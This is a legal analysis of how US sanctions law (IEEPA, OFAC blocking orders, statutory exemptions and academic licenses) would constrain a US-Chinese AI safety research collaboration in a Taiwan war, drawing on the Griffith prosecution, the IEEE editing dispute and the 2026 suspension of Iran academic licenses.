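Blocking a ministry would create more doubt about which universities were covered. The Ministry of Education supervises Tsinghua and Peking universities, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, which do a lot of military research. Chinese public universities have no shareholders, so it is unclear how the 50 percent rule would apply to them. OFAC could settle the question by publishing brief guidance. Until it did, many US banks and university lawyers would probably treat every university under a blocked ministry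 as blocked.

An order against a single university is narrower and clearer. In August 2022 the State Department blocked Skoltech, a research university near Moscow that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had helped to found. The order did not make dealings with other Russian universities illegal. Employees of a blocked university are not personally blocked, but a US researcher who helps one of them with university work is providing a service to the university.

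An order against the whole Chinese government could cover almost all academic research in the country. When President Trump blocked the government of Venezuela in August 2019, his order defined the government to include every agency and subdivision, anyone they owned or controlled, and anyone acting for them. The same wording for China would cover the state universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It would also remove the doubt about the 50 percent rule, because control would be enough. OFAC soon issued a general license for dealings with individual Venezuelan state employees who worked in health or education, including at universities. Without a similar license for China, US researchers would have very few Chinese partners left.

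### Chinese AI bodies on US lists

Many of the Chinese AI organizations that US researchers know best have been on lists that do not impose blocking sanctions. The table shows when US agencies acted. Agencies also remove names, so a researcher has to check the current lists before each dealing.

| Body | What it does | US listing |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Image recognition and AI models | Entity List, October 2019; Treasury's military-industrial investment list, December 2021 |
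| Megvii | Image recognition | Entity List, October 2019; Treasury's military-industrial investment list, December 2021 |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition and language models | Entity List, October 2019 |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | State university | Entity List, June 2020 |
| Zhipu AI | Language models | Entity List, January 2025 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Nonprofit research | Entity List, March 2025 |

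None of these listings bars a US researcher from writing a paper with a listed body's staff. OFAC has blocked Chinese technology companies for other reasons, including the cybersecurity firm Integrity Technology Group, which it put on the SDN List in January 2025 for its part in hacking US networks. In a war, OFAC could add any body in the table to the SDN List in a day.

### Confiscation

A freeze leaves the institute as the owner, but since 2001 IEEPA has also let the President confiscate foreign property if two conditions are met. The United States must be "engaged in armed hostilities" or have been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and the President must determine that the owner planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack against the United States. If China invaded Taiwan and US forces stayed out, the President could freeze Chinese assets but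 not confiscate them under this clause.

The President can use this clause without a declaration of war by Congress. In March 2003, President George W. Bush found that the United States and Iraq were in armed hostilities (the finding is in the notes to the U.S. Code) and took about $1.7 billion of Iraqi government money held in US banks. The clause is still narrower than the 1917 Act, which lets the President take any foreign property in wartime. To seize the Beijing institute's share of a jointly written testing tool, the President would have to determine that the institute had aided the fighting. Work for the Chinese military might be enough, since the statute does not define "aided".

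### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court struck them down by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The statute lets the President "regulate" imports, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this power does not include taxing them. No earlier president had claimed that the statute authorized tariffs.

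The ruling gives blocked institutes little help. Roberts contrasted tariffs with what presidents normally do under IEEPA, such as "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions." One of the orders he cited, from 1995, prohibits dealings with people who threaten the Middle East peace process. Freezing a Chinese university's account is much closer to that order than to a tariff.

Challengers would have better prospects against a new kind of measure, such as a large fee that the President charged US laboratories for each licensed exchange with China. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive branch uses a power of great economic or political importance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Challengers could use both arguments against the fee, because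 it would look like a tax. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

The case also shows how long a restriction can last before a court removes it. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their decisions (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until February 2026, about a year after the first tariffs. A joint study could easily be abandoned in that time, even if its researchers eventually won in court.

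### Plans for a Taiwan crisis

Much of the public planning for sanctions on China concerns trade and finance. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan Crisis* (Vest and Kratz, 2023), a report from the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, sets out scenarios for sanctions on China's financial system, its party and military leaders, and its industries. Research is not among these categories, though a military university could fall under the second. The Atlantic Council (2023) estimates that severe sanctions could disrupt more than $3 trillion in trade and financial flows. Disruption on that scale makes an order against the whole Chinese state less likely at the start of a war than one against banks and military suppliers.

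Some members of Congress want to decide on sanctions in advance. In April 2023 a House committee simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and concluded that sanctions could deter one only if Washington threatened them early and clearly, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *The STAND with Taiwan Act* (2024). Senator Dan Sullivan has proposed a law to make that threat. He and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the latest version, the *STAND with Taiwan Act of 2026*, in March 2026.

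The bill would require the President to determine every 30 days whether China had attacked or blockaded Taiwan or seized territory from it, or was about to. Congress could also make that determination by joint resolution. A positive determination by either would require most of the sanctions to begin within three days, and the blocking sanctions would not need a declared emergency.

Several of its provisions would affect researchers:

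- The President would have to block all members of China's State Council, including every minister.
- Any foreign person who knowingly gave the Chinese military goods, services or technology would also be subject to blocking. "Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known, so a university laboratory with a military contract would be at risk.
- The Treasury would have to block commercial entities that the state partly owns and ultimately controls. A state-run AI company would fit this description better than a public university would.
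- US banks could not process transfers to or from China. The one exception requires a licensed transaction that does not debit or credit "a Chinese account". On its plain words, a foundation with a license still could not pay an institute's bank in Beijing.

The bill mentions AI only as one of the industries in which US financial institutions could not invest. It has exceptions for promoting democracy, intelligence work, international obligations and importing goods, but none for research. The President could waive a sanction for 90 days at a time, but only after determining that the waiver served US security, supported Taiwan's security and helped restore the military positions that existed before the attack. A waiver for an AI safety study seems unlikely to meet the last condition.

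Congress's *Deter PRC Aggression Against Taiwan Act* (2025) is a milder bill, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported in October 2025. It would create a task force to choose sanctions targets in advance and to plan "licenses, exemptions, carve-outs" that could reduce the harm to the United States and its allies, but it would impose no sanctions itself. The bill does not mention research either, but a task force with these instructions could draft a license for safety research before a war, whereas officials might have three days to do so under Sullivan's bill.

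### Penalties

OFAC can fine someone who violates IEEPA by honest mistake, because the statute sets no mental state for civil fines and OFAC applies strict liability. The maximum fine is $377,700 (the statutory $250,000, as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If OFAC blocked the Beijing institute and a postdoc sent it code an hour later, OFAC could fine the postdoc even if the news had not reached the laboratory. In practice, OFAC considers what the person knew, how much harm followed and whether the person reported the violation, so a first mistake of this kind would probably end in a warning letter.

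As under the 1917 Act, a violation is a crime only if it is willful, though prosecutors need not prove that the defendant knew which regulation the conduct broke. The maximum penalty is also the same, at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Both laws set a ten-year time limit for civil and criminal cases, so an email sent in the first week of a war could lead to a charge long after the fighting ended.

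The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) bars courts from holding people liable for what they do, or fail to do, in good faith reliance on the statute or its regulations. A university that cancelled a legal project because it misread an order would have a strong defense if its Chinese partner sued, but one that continued an illegal project by mistake could be fined. University lawyers therefore have good reason to cancel projects whenever the rules are unclear.

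### The Griffith case

The best-known IEEPA prosecution of a US citizen for giving a technical talk is that of Virgil Griffith, who lived in Singapore and worked for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Castel (2021) set out both sides' accounts in *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith*, when he ruled on Griffith's motion to dismiss the charge.

In 2018 Griffith texted a colleague about setting up an Ethereum computer in North Korea, adding that it would help the country "circumvent the current sanctions on them." In January 2019 he asked the State Department for permission to attend a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. It refused, but he obtained a visa through North Korea's mission in New York and spoke at the conference that April, to about 100 people by his own account. Back in Singapore, he reported the trip to the US embassy. He later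 gave the FBI several interviews and handed over his phone. Agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport in November 2019, and a grand jury charged him with one count of conspiring to violate IEEPA by providing services to North Korea.

Griffith argued that an unpaid talk was not a service. Castel followed *Banki* and held that payment was unnecessary.

Griffith also argued that the talk fell under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because he had presented only what anyone could find through Google. OFAC limits that exemption to works that already exist in finished form. The government said it could show that Griffith had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and taken questions. Judge Castel accepted OFAC's limit and left the factual dispute to a jury. He also noted that the charge was conspiracy, so Griffith could be guilty of planning to provide other services even if the talk was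 exempt.

Castel also rejected Griffith's free-speech argument. Griffith's last main argument was that "services" was too vague to give fair warning. Castel answered that prosecutors would have to prove willfulness, and a person who knows an act is illegal has little basis to claim he had no warning.

Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, so no jury decided whether his talk was a service. Castel sentenced him in April 2022 to 63 months in prison, three years of supervised release and a $100,000 fine. In *United States Citizen Who Conspired To Assist North Korea In Evading Sanctions*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said he had tailored his presentations to the North Korean audience, explained how to launder money, and later tried to recruit other Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice also charged the conference's two European organizers, which shows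 that foreigners who work with an American can face charges too. A court later cut seven months from Griffith's sentence, according to NK News' *US crypto guru who helped North Korea evade sanctions gets reduced sentence* (2025). He left prison in April 2025 and was seeking a pardon, CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Leaves Prison, Seeks Pardon* (2025) reported.

Griffith's case does not prove that every talk to a sanctioned audience leads to prison, because the government had refused him permission to travel and he had written that the work would help North Korea get around sanctions. The North Korea rules also ban services to anyone in the country, while an ordinary blocking order covers only the persons it names and the companies they own. His argument about the exemption might have a better chance today, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general rule that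 judges must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But Castel's definition of a service does not depend on the speaker's motives, so an unpaid lecture written for a blocked institute could be a service even if its only purpose was to prevent accidents.

### The joint project under a blocking order

If the President blocked only Chinese arms makers and banks, and the Beijing institute was neither listed nor owned by a listed body, the joint project would remain legal under IEEPA. Paying the institute would still be difficult, because it might have no bank that a US bank could deal with.

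If OFAC blocked the institute, the payment for computing costs would be the clearest violation. Sharing unreleased model weights would be nearly as clear a violation, since weights are valuable and the institute could use them immediately. Sending or receiving unpublished code and test results would also be risky, because the US side would also be barred from receiving goods or services from the institute. The researchers could argue that code and data are exempt as informational materials, but OFAC would answer that the exemption does not cover unfinished work.

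Whether email and video calls were legal would depend on what the two people said. IEEPA does not let the President ban personal communication that transfers nothing of value. Asking whether the partner's family was safe would be legal, but an hour spent redesigning the institute's test could count as a service. Drafting the joint paper would raise the same problem, since each author would be improving the other's work.

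IEEPA can be stricter than the 1917 Act for the meeting in Singapore. Read literally, the 1917 Act does not cover a conversation held abroad. OFAC's rules apply to US citizens everywhere, as Griffith found, so advice that would be an illegal service if given by video from California would also be illegal if given in person in Singapore. The researcher could fly there and have dinner with the partner, but could not give the institute technical help or pay for its travel.

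## Talk and publications that sanctions law exempts

IEEPA withholds some powers from the President even in an emergency. Its exemptions are in subsection (b) of 50 U.S.C. 1702, the same section that grants the power to block property. Because the exemptions limit the powers the statute grants, an executive order cannot override them, and a researcher whose activity falls within one needs no license. The main uncertainty is how far they protect work that US and Chinese researchers have not finished.

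### What the President may not ban

Under the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, the President may not regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly":

- any postal, telegraphic, telephonic or other personal communication that does not transfer anything of value;
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine, meant to relieve human suffering;
- the import or export of "any information or informational materials," commercial or not, in any format;
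- transactions "ordinarily incident to travel" to or from any country, including living expenses, personal baggage and arranging the trip.

The President can override only the exemption for donations, for example if they would endanger US forces in combat. That exemption would hardly help AI researchers, since it covers goods such as food and medicine, not computing time.

The exemption for personal communication covers newer media than the telephone. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024), a law firm's note, cites *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, a challenge to the President's 2020 attempt to ban the video app under IEEPA. The government argued that what users shared had economic value to TikTok. The judge answered that every company that carries messages profits from them, so this argument would leave almost nothing exempt. A video call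 to Beijing therefore does not lose the exemption just because a company earns money from the software. It does lose the exemption if the callers themselves transfer something of value, a phrase IEEPA does not define. Advice that a laboratory would pay a consultant for probably counts as something of value.

Despite the travel exemption, the State Department can restrict the use of passports under a different law. Since 2017 it has barred Americans from using ordinary passports to visit North Korea, so Griffith had to ask it for permission. It could impose the same restriction on travel to China, but Americans could still use their passports to go to Singapore.

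The exemptions may also not apply when an order relies on a second statute. *OFAC takes the position that certain kinds of SDN participation*, from another law firm, Hogan Lovells, explains that OFAC does not apply them to anyone blocked under the main 2001 counterterrorism order. That order also relies on a 1945 law for carrying out United Nations decisions. A new order over Taiwan could not easily do so, because China can veto Security Council sanctions. But OFAC has used the counterterrorism order against Chinese suppliers of the Houthi movement in Yemen, and could use it against others. Before relying on an exemption, a researcher would have to check which order OFAC had used to block the institute.

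### How publications became exempt

When Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, it exempted only personal communication and donations, so a President could still stop a shipment of foreign magazines by treating it as an ordinary purchase of goods. Presidents had used other sanctions powers this way throughout the Cold War, according to Just Security's *Treasury's Reversal on Sanctions Authority Is a Victory for Free Speech*.

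Congress added the exemption for informational materials in 1988, through an amendment by Howard Berman, a Democratic representative from California. In *Letter from Rep. Berman to Richard Newcomb, Director of OFAC*, Berman (2004) gave two reasons for it: spreading American ideas, especially to people under oppressive governments, served the national interest, and Americans had a right to satisfy their curiosity about the world.

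The Treasury read the amendment narrowly and at first limited it to physical objects. Congress widened it in 1994 in a provision titled "Free Trade in Ideas," which added the words "regardless of format or medium of transmission," along with compact disks, artworks and news wire feeds. The same law created the travel exemption. U.S. Congress' *H.R. Conf. Rep. 103-482* (1994) also states that the President should not restrict travel or exchanges for informational or educational purposes. That statement is only the "sense of the Congress," so a researcher could cite it in court to help interpret the exemptions but could not enforce it.

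### The exception for controlled technology

The exemption for informational materials does not cover items whose export the United States controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons or terrorism, nor anything that the espionage laws forbid people to send. These limits apply only to exports, so they would not remove the exemption for code that the Beijing partner sent to California, though OFAC's other conditions might.

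In a letter on scientific publishing, OFAC (2004) warned that technical information can need an export license even if it is on no control list. One example is information the sender has reason to know will help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the joint project, a detailed account of how a model answered questions about pathogens would carry more risk than a test of whether it lies to its evaluators.

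The exception refers to the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress has since repealed. TURBOFAC, a commercial database of OFAC rulings, discusses how the 2018 law that replaced the Act may affect the exemption. A defendant who persuaded a court that the exception now refers to nothing would gain little, because BIS enforces export controls under the 2018 law, and IEEPA's exemptions do not limit that law.

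### Finished work and work in progress

OFAC's regulations exclude from the exemption materials "not fully created and in existence at the date of the transactions," a condition that the statute does not contain. They also exclude any "substantive or artistic alteration or enhancement" of a work, along with marketing and business consulting. Universities treat these limits as current law, and the University of California's *International Collaborations and Economic and Trade Sanctions (OFAC)* repeats the first two in its advice to researchers.

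Under this test, the exemption depends on whether the work is finished when it is shared. Suppose the Beijing partner finishes a paper in March and emails it to California in April. The US researcher may read it, cite it and post it online, because it was finished before it was sent. If the two instead start planning a paper in April and finish it in June, each email in between concerns a work that does not yet exist, so OFAC treats the US author's contribution as a service to the partner. Anyone may import or export the finished paper in June, but that does not make the work done in April and May legal.

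OFAC reasonably worries that services could be disguised as documents. An American engineer could redesign a blocked company's factory and deliver the design as a report. If every document were exempt from the start, the ban on services would barely restrict professions that deliver their work as documents. Critics reply that the statute protects "any information" and forbids indirect bans as well as direct ones, and that a rule that lets people import a book but not help write it is an indirect ban on the book. Export Law Blog's *OFAC Guidance To Publishers* (2016) calls OFAC's position on editing "dubious."

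The critics are more convincing about scholarship meant for every reader, while OFAC is more convincing about work made for one client. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied planning software to Iranian companies and agreed to help them build plants. The court deferred to OFAC's test as a reasonable reading of the statute, as Judge Castel later did in Griffith's case, but courts no longer owe OFAC that deference.

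### The dispute over editing

The largest dispute about the test involved the IEEE, a US-based society of electrical and computer engineers that publishes more than 100 journals. In 2001 a bank refused to send the society's money to Tehran for an engineering conference, according to PEN America's *U.S. Embargo Extended to Editing Articles*. The IEEE asked OFAC what the law allowed and, while it waited, restricted its dealings with embargoed countries, including Iran, where it had about 1,700 members. More than 5,000 members signed a petition against the IEEE's restrictions, and the American Institute of Physics and the American Association for the Advancement of Science refused to follow OFAC's rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Treasury Department Issues Free Press Ruling* (2004).

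In a September 30, 2003 ruling quoted in Perspectives on History (2004), OFAC said that reordering sentences, correcting grammar or replacing "inappropriate words" in an Iranian manuscript was illegal without a license because it might improve the manuscript. A journal could still print an Iranian paper unedited. OFAC's director, Richard Newcomb, defended the ruling by saying that the IEEE was "taking in manuscripts and substantially doing things to them."

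In his letter to Newcomb, Berman called this reading of his amendment "patently absurd." He argued that editing is incidental to publishing, so the exemption should cover both. Without editing, a journal would have to print papers with no proper review or reject good ones.

OFAC conceded most of this in its letter of April 2, 2004. It allowed routine copy editing, and it allowed peer reviewers to point out errors, ask for more data and suggest changes, because the author decides whether to act on the comments and does the rewriting. But it kept the ban on joint writing, explaining that a prohibited service occurs when a "collaborative interaction" between a US scholar and an author in an embargoed country results in "co-authorship or the equivalent thereof." IEEE Spectrum concluded that the letter had effectively ruled out joint research projects and coauthored papers.

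Publishers were still dissatisfied, partly because the letter described only the IEEE's procedures. On September 27, 2004, two associations of scholarly publishers sued OFAC, along with the writers' group PEN and the publisher Arcade. They argued that the regulations violated the 1917 Act, IEEPA and the First Amendment, according to Physics Today's *Publishers Sue US Treasury* (2004).

Shirin Ebadi, an Iranian lawyer who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, brought a second suit. She could not publish her planned memoir in Iran, and the regulations barred American publishers from helping with a book that did not yet exist. AUPresses, the university presses' association, argued that the book would therefore never be written.

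### Licenses instead of a wider exemption

OFAC responded in December 2004 with *Cuban Assets Control Regulations, Sudanese Sanctions Regulations, Iranian Transactions Regulations*, which issued general licenses for Cuba, Sudan and Iran. These let Americans collaborate on written publications, make substantive edits to them, and pay advances and royalties. The licenses excluded the three governments, but not their academic and research institutions. Similar wording for China would let a US researcher co-write a publication with someone at a state university.

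The licenses would still leave out much of an AI project. They do not cover software development, and they exclude customized consulting, even in writing. Two authors could draft a paper about a test for deceptive models, but they could not rely on the licenses to build the test together.

Both lawsuits ended in 2007 without a ruling on the "fully created" test. AUPresses' *The OFAC Lawsuit* describes the terms as favorable to the publishers. But OFAC had allowed joint writing under a license it could withdraw, without conceding that the statute already protected such work. That difference mattered in 2026, when OFAC suspended several licenses for academic exchange with Iran. A new sanctions program against China would start without a publishing license unless OFAC issued one.

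OFAC's position on peer review has also become stricter since the 2004 IEEE letter. Sanction Law's *OFAC Issues Guidance on Publishing Activities* quotes guidance from October 2016 under which a journal may review a paper to decide whether to print it as submitted, but needs a license to return it to the author with "editorial comments or general suggestions." The 2004 letter had allowed such comments, which are the main thing an author gets from peer review. TURBOFAC's commentary says the 2016 guidance appears to return to the stricter view of 2003. For Iran and Cuba, the publishing licenses allowed these comments. Under a China program without such a license, a US conference might have to accept or reject a blocked institute's paper without telling its authors why.

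### Talks based on published work

A university once asked OFAC whether its professors could give ordinary academic talks at civil engineering conferences in Iran if they used only published material. The professors could legally have mailed the same papers to everyone in the audience, and the university argued that a talk drawn from exempt publications must also be exempt. OFAC disagreed. In a letter that TURBOFAC reproduces in part, it wrote that presenting such papers in Iran was illegal without a specific license.

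OFAC's reasoning fits its view that a live talk is a new service, even if it contains no new facts. But the Iran regulations, like those on North Korea, ban services to the whole country, so the letter is weak evidence of how OFAC would treat a talk at a Chinese university it had not blocked.

### The Beirut conference

OFAC was more lenient about talks at a political conference. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a US nonprofit, runs small conferences where journalists, academics and others question political figures in the Middle East. In April 2022 it asked OFAC for permission to include five speakers at an event in Beirut. Three were on the SDN List, including Usama Hamdan of Hamas and the Lebanese politician Gebran Bassil. The other two belonged to Hezbollah, which the United States has blocked as a terrorist organization.

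OFAC refused in December 2022, on the ground that giving the speakers an audience was a prohibited service. The Foundation sued a year later with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University. On November 8, 2024, OFAC (2024) revoked its refusal and decided that the Foundation had never needed a license. Morgan Lewis lists the four facts on which the decision rested:

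- The Foundation would make no payment to the speakers or for their benefit.
- It would give them no transport, lodging, speaking fee or other item of value.
- It organized the event on its own initiative and did not act on behalf of any blocked person.
- It would give the speakers no specialized training or assistance, and they would neither give such training to other attendees nor receive it from them.

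The Foundation charged the audience a substantial fee, but this did not change the result. The letter also covers online events. OFAC also warned that sanctioned people have used conferences to recruit attendees and collect intelligence on them. It would surely repeat that warning about a Chinese institute in wartime.

In the letter, OFAC found that hosting the speakers was not a service. The letter quotes IEEPA's exemptions, but Hogan Lovells points out that OFAC did not rely on them. OFAC could not easily have done so, because Hamdan is blocked under the counterterrorism order. Its reasoning could help researchers even where the exemptions do not apply, but it is narrow, because OFAC tied it to one organizer and to political dialogue. Morgan Lewis advises people who meet sanctioned persons not to give or receive technical information.

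The Middle East Studies Association wanted to hold an online event with Francesca Albanese, a United Nations human rights expert whom the State Department had sanctioned. In December 2025, the Treasury confirmed in a letter to the association that hosting her speech, asking her questions and sharing research with her were "not prohibited," according to the association's *Trump Administration Concedes U.S. Researchers may Talk with Francesca Albanese* (2025). An AI researcher could cite the statement about sharing research, though nothing suggests that the Treasury had source code in mind.

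A continuing position is riskier than a single event. Georgetown University ended its affiliation with Albanese after the sanctions, and a spokesperson told The Hoya, the university's student newspaper, that federal law prohibits such affiliations. A visiting post for the Beijing partner could raise the same problem if OFAC blocked the partner personally.

The Treasury still claims the power to regulate expert advice. In 2026 Josh Paul, a former State Department official, asked whether he could testify in a Canadian lawsuit at the request of lawyers for a sanctioned Palestinian group. The Treasury gave him a license with a time limit and conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented him, had wanted a public statement that he needed no license. By granting the license, the Treasury implied that it could have refused.

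### The exemptions and the joint project

Suppose OFAC blocks the Beijing institute under an order based only on IEEPA, issues no general license, and the project involves nothing BIS controls. The table shows how OFAC's current reading would apply when the partner is working for the institute.

| Act | Clearly exempt | Arguable | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and video | Personal news; setting a date to meet | Discussing findings already published | Redesigning the institute's tests |
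| Unpublished code and results | A finished written report for general readers | Finished code or raw test data | Code written or repaired for the institute |
| Model weights | None | Weights finished before the exchange | Weights trained or adjusted for the institute |
| Joint paper | Reading, citing or printing the partner's finished paper | Sending the partner peer reviewers' comments | Writing the paper together |
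| Computing costs | None | None | Any payment |
| Meeting in Singapore | The US researcher's own flight and hotel | A public talk on finished work; buying the partner's ticket | Training the institute's staff |

Whether the exemption covers code and weights depends on what "information" means. A file of weights that a laboratory completed last year is fully created, and the statute protects information in any format. But weights are also functional, since the institute could run them the afternoon it received them. The government has already taken the narrower view in a 2025 Justice Department rule under IEEPA, which restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries. That rule keeps the exemption for personal communications but limits informational materials to expressive works and excludes technical or functional data. The statute contains no such limit.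 A court might be more willing to exempt a table of test results, which people read, than weights, which mainly run on machines.

Instead of a joint paper, the two sides could each publish their own study and cite the other's, which would be exempt if each worked independently. But if they privately agreed on the experiments, divided up the analysis and corrected each other's drafts, OFAC could call the result the "equivalent" of co-authorship, whatever names appeared on the title pages.

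In Singapore, the US researcher could meet the first three Beirut conditions by paying the partner nothing, providing no hotel room and organizing the event independently. The fourth is harder to meet, because people often learn a technique from a useful conversation about AI testing. A public lecture on a published study is much closer to the Beirut event than a closed workshop for the institute's engineers would be, though the civil engineering letter shows that OFAC may treat even a lecture as a service. Buying the partner's plane ticket would be risky. The travel exemption covers the "arrangement or facilitation" of travel, but OFAC excused the Beirut organizers partly because they offered no transport.

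## Licenses for academic exchange and their suspension for Iran in 2026

Work covered by sanctions needs a license unless IEEPA exempts it. In August 2026, during an undeclared war, OFAC suspended its main academic licenses for Iran. This is the best recent example of what can happen to such licenses in a conflict run under emergency powers.

### How OFAC gives permission

A general license needs no application, so OFAC does not confirm that a particular project qualifies. A university that relies on one must keep records of the project for ten years and can be fined if it misreads the terms.

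A specific license requires an application, which anyone with an interest in the transaction may file, even a blocked institute. For the joint project, the US university would normally file it. The application would have to name everyone involved, including the foundation that pays, and describe the work, the payments and the dates. The university would also need to persuade OFAC that the project fits US policy, and OFAC often asks the State Department for its view. If OFAC refused, the university could ask why and apply again.

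OFAC has no general deadline for deciding license applications. The University of California's *OFAC Suspends Key Iran-Related Authorizations Affecting Academic Activities* (2026) tells staff to expect to wait 3 to 12 months or longer for a license, and to stop any activity that needs one until they have it. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so permission to test a model could arrive after the developer has retired it.

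OFAC can change or revoke either kind of license at any time, without a vote in Congress or a hearing for the people who depend on it. The law firm Steptoe (2026) warns that general licenses can disappear "with little advance notice" when foreign policy changes. A stated end date doesn't guarantee that a license will last that long. OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026), published on June 22, announced a license allowing sales of Iranian oil through August 21. OFAC's *Issuance of Amended Iran-related General License* (2026) states that the office revoked that license on July 7, more than six weeks early.

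### What the Iran licenses had allowed

The United States has had a near-total embargo on Iran since 1995. Without a license or an exemption, Americans may not provide services to anyone there, so even teaching a class online can be illegal. OFAC gradually made exceptions for education.

OFAC's *General License G* (2014) was the broadest of these licenses. It let US universities sign student-exchange agreements with Iranian universities, pay scholarships, process applications and recruit Iranian professors. People in Iran could take undergraduate-level online courses in the humanities, social sciences, law and business, plus the introductory science and mathematics required for degrees in those fields. Students at US universities could do noncommercial research at Iranian universities, but above the undergraduate level only in the humanities, social sciences, law and business. The license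 never allowed exports of software or technology. Even before the war, a US doctoral student in computer science could not have used it to test AI models in Tehran.

Section 560.544 of the Iran regulations let US colleges with programs in third countries hire Iranian teachers and enroll Iranian students, with similar limits on subjects, as the law firm Davis Polk explains in *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026).

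Section 560.554, which mattered more to AI researchers, covered services connected with Iranians' participation in public conferences in the United States or third countries. A US scientific society could use it to host an Iranian engineer's talk in Singapore if the engineer was not taking part on behalf of the Iranian government and was not blocked under certain other sanctions.

### Six months of war before the suspension

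The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026 (Becatoros, Magdy and Superville 2026, *Iran and the US say a Strait of Hormuz deal is close*). Congress did not declare war. In June, both chambers voted to direct the President to withdraw US forces from the fighting, the first such vote by both since the War Powers Act of 1973 (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The vote did not affect the sanctions, which rest on separate emergency powers.

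The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but it collapsed within weeks. Brennan (2026) reported in *20 ships crossed Strait of Hormuz over weekend, Kpler says* that they were still exchanging strikes in early August, although President Trump had again held back from resuming major attacks. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iranian attacks had nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

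The academic licenses had stayed in force through all of this, including the heaviest bombing. OFAC suspended them on August 24, as part of a Treasury campaign to make Iran reopen the strait and accept a peace agreement. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2026), the rule that suspended them, cited Iran's attacks on US partners, its weapons programs, its support for terrorist groups and its disruption of energy markets. It did not allege that anyone had misused an academic license. The same rule suspended licenses for sports exchanges and for sending money to relatives. The timing and the stated reasons suggest that US officials were using academic exchange as a bargaining tool, and had not considered it dangerous enough to stop when the fighting began.

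As usual, OFAC did not ask for public comment. The suspension took effect two days before the rule was due to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

General License BB, a temporary permission, gave universities 15 days, until 12:01 a.m. on September 8, to wind down their existing activities. It covered only the steps needed to end an activity, so a professor could not use it to finish teaching a fall course. OFAC's *Publication of Iran-Related Web General Licenses AA and BB* (2026) also gave anyone dealing with La Nivernaise de Raffinage, a newly sanctioned refining company, 60 days, until October 23.

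### What universities told their staff, and what stayed lawful

Three days after the suspension, UC Riverside's *Urgent message about interactions with Iran* (2026) told staff that the export control office must review every new or previously unreviewed activity involving Iran, including co-authorship, conferences and data transfers. UC San Diego's *Overview of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026) lists activities that need a license review, including collaborating with anyone who ordinarily lives in Iran and letting such a person join an online event hosted in the United States.

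These instructions go further than the suspension. OFAC left its publishing license for Iran in place, so Americans can still write papers with academics at Iranian universities. A review can still allow collaboration, and there is a good reason for one. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs warns faculty in *Working with Iranian Collaborators* (2026) not to assume that a collaboration is covered "merely because a publication may ultimately result." Running experiments for an Iranian laboratory, for example, is a service even if the results later appear in a journal. Still, some researchers will probably drop a co-author to avoid the paperwork.

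The table shows what each activity depended on before the suspension and after the wind-down.

| Activity | Before August 24 | From September 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or reposting an Iranian researcher's finished paper | Exempt by statute | Exempt by statute |
| Personal email that transfers nothing of value | Exempt by statute | Exempt by statute |
| Writing a paper with an academic in Iran | General license | General license |
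| An Iranian student's courses in the United States on a valid visa | General license | General license |
| Hosting an Iranian speaker at a public conference | General license | Specific license needed |
| Teaching an online history course to undergraduates in Iran | General license | Specific license needed |
| Doctoral research in computer science at an Iranian university | Specific license needed | Specific license needed |

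OFAC cannot suspend the exemptions in the first two rows, but it could publish another rule withdrawing the licenses for co-writing papers and for students on visas.

### From suspension to a presumption of denial

At first, OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) told universities and others who had relied on the suspended licenses where to apply for specific licenses. OFAC removed that advice when it updated the notice on September 8.

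Two days later, OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) announced a "presumption of denial" for Iran-related license applications. It made exceptions where the law requires a license and in circumstances such as a risk to life, limb or environmental safety. An ordinary student exchange or joint workshop fits neither exception. A university that applied in late August, expecting to wait a year, now has little reason to expect approval.

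On September 8 OFAC also suspended its aircraft safety policy, under which companies could apply for permission to supply parts and services that kept Iran's civilian airliners safe to fly. This precedent suggests that a safety purpose might not protect AI safety research in a war with China. The exception for risk to life might help with an urgent warning, such as evidence that a widely available model gives working instructions for a biological weapon, but it would be much harder to use for a two-year study of whether models deceive their evaluators.

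OFAC also announced on September 10 that an individual had agreed to pay $1,427,230 to settle a case over consulting for one of Iran's leading software companies. The person had also received dividends from Iran and bought property there, so the case is a poor guide to how OFAC would treat unpaid academic advice.

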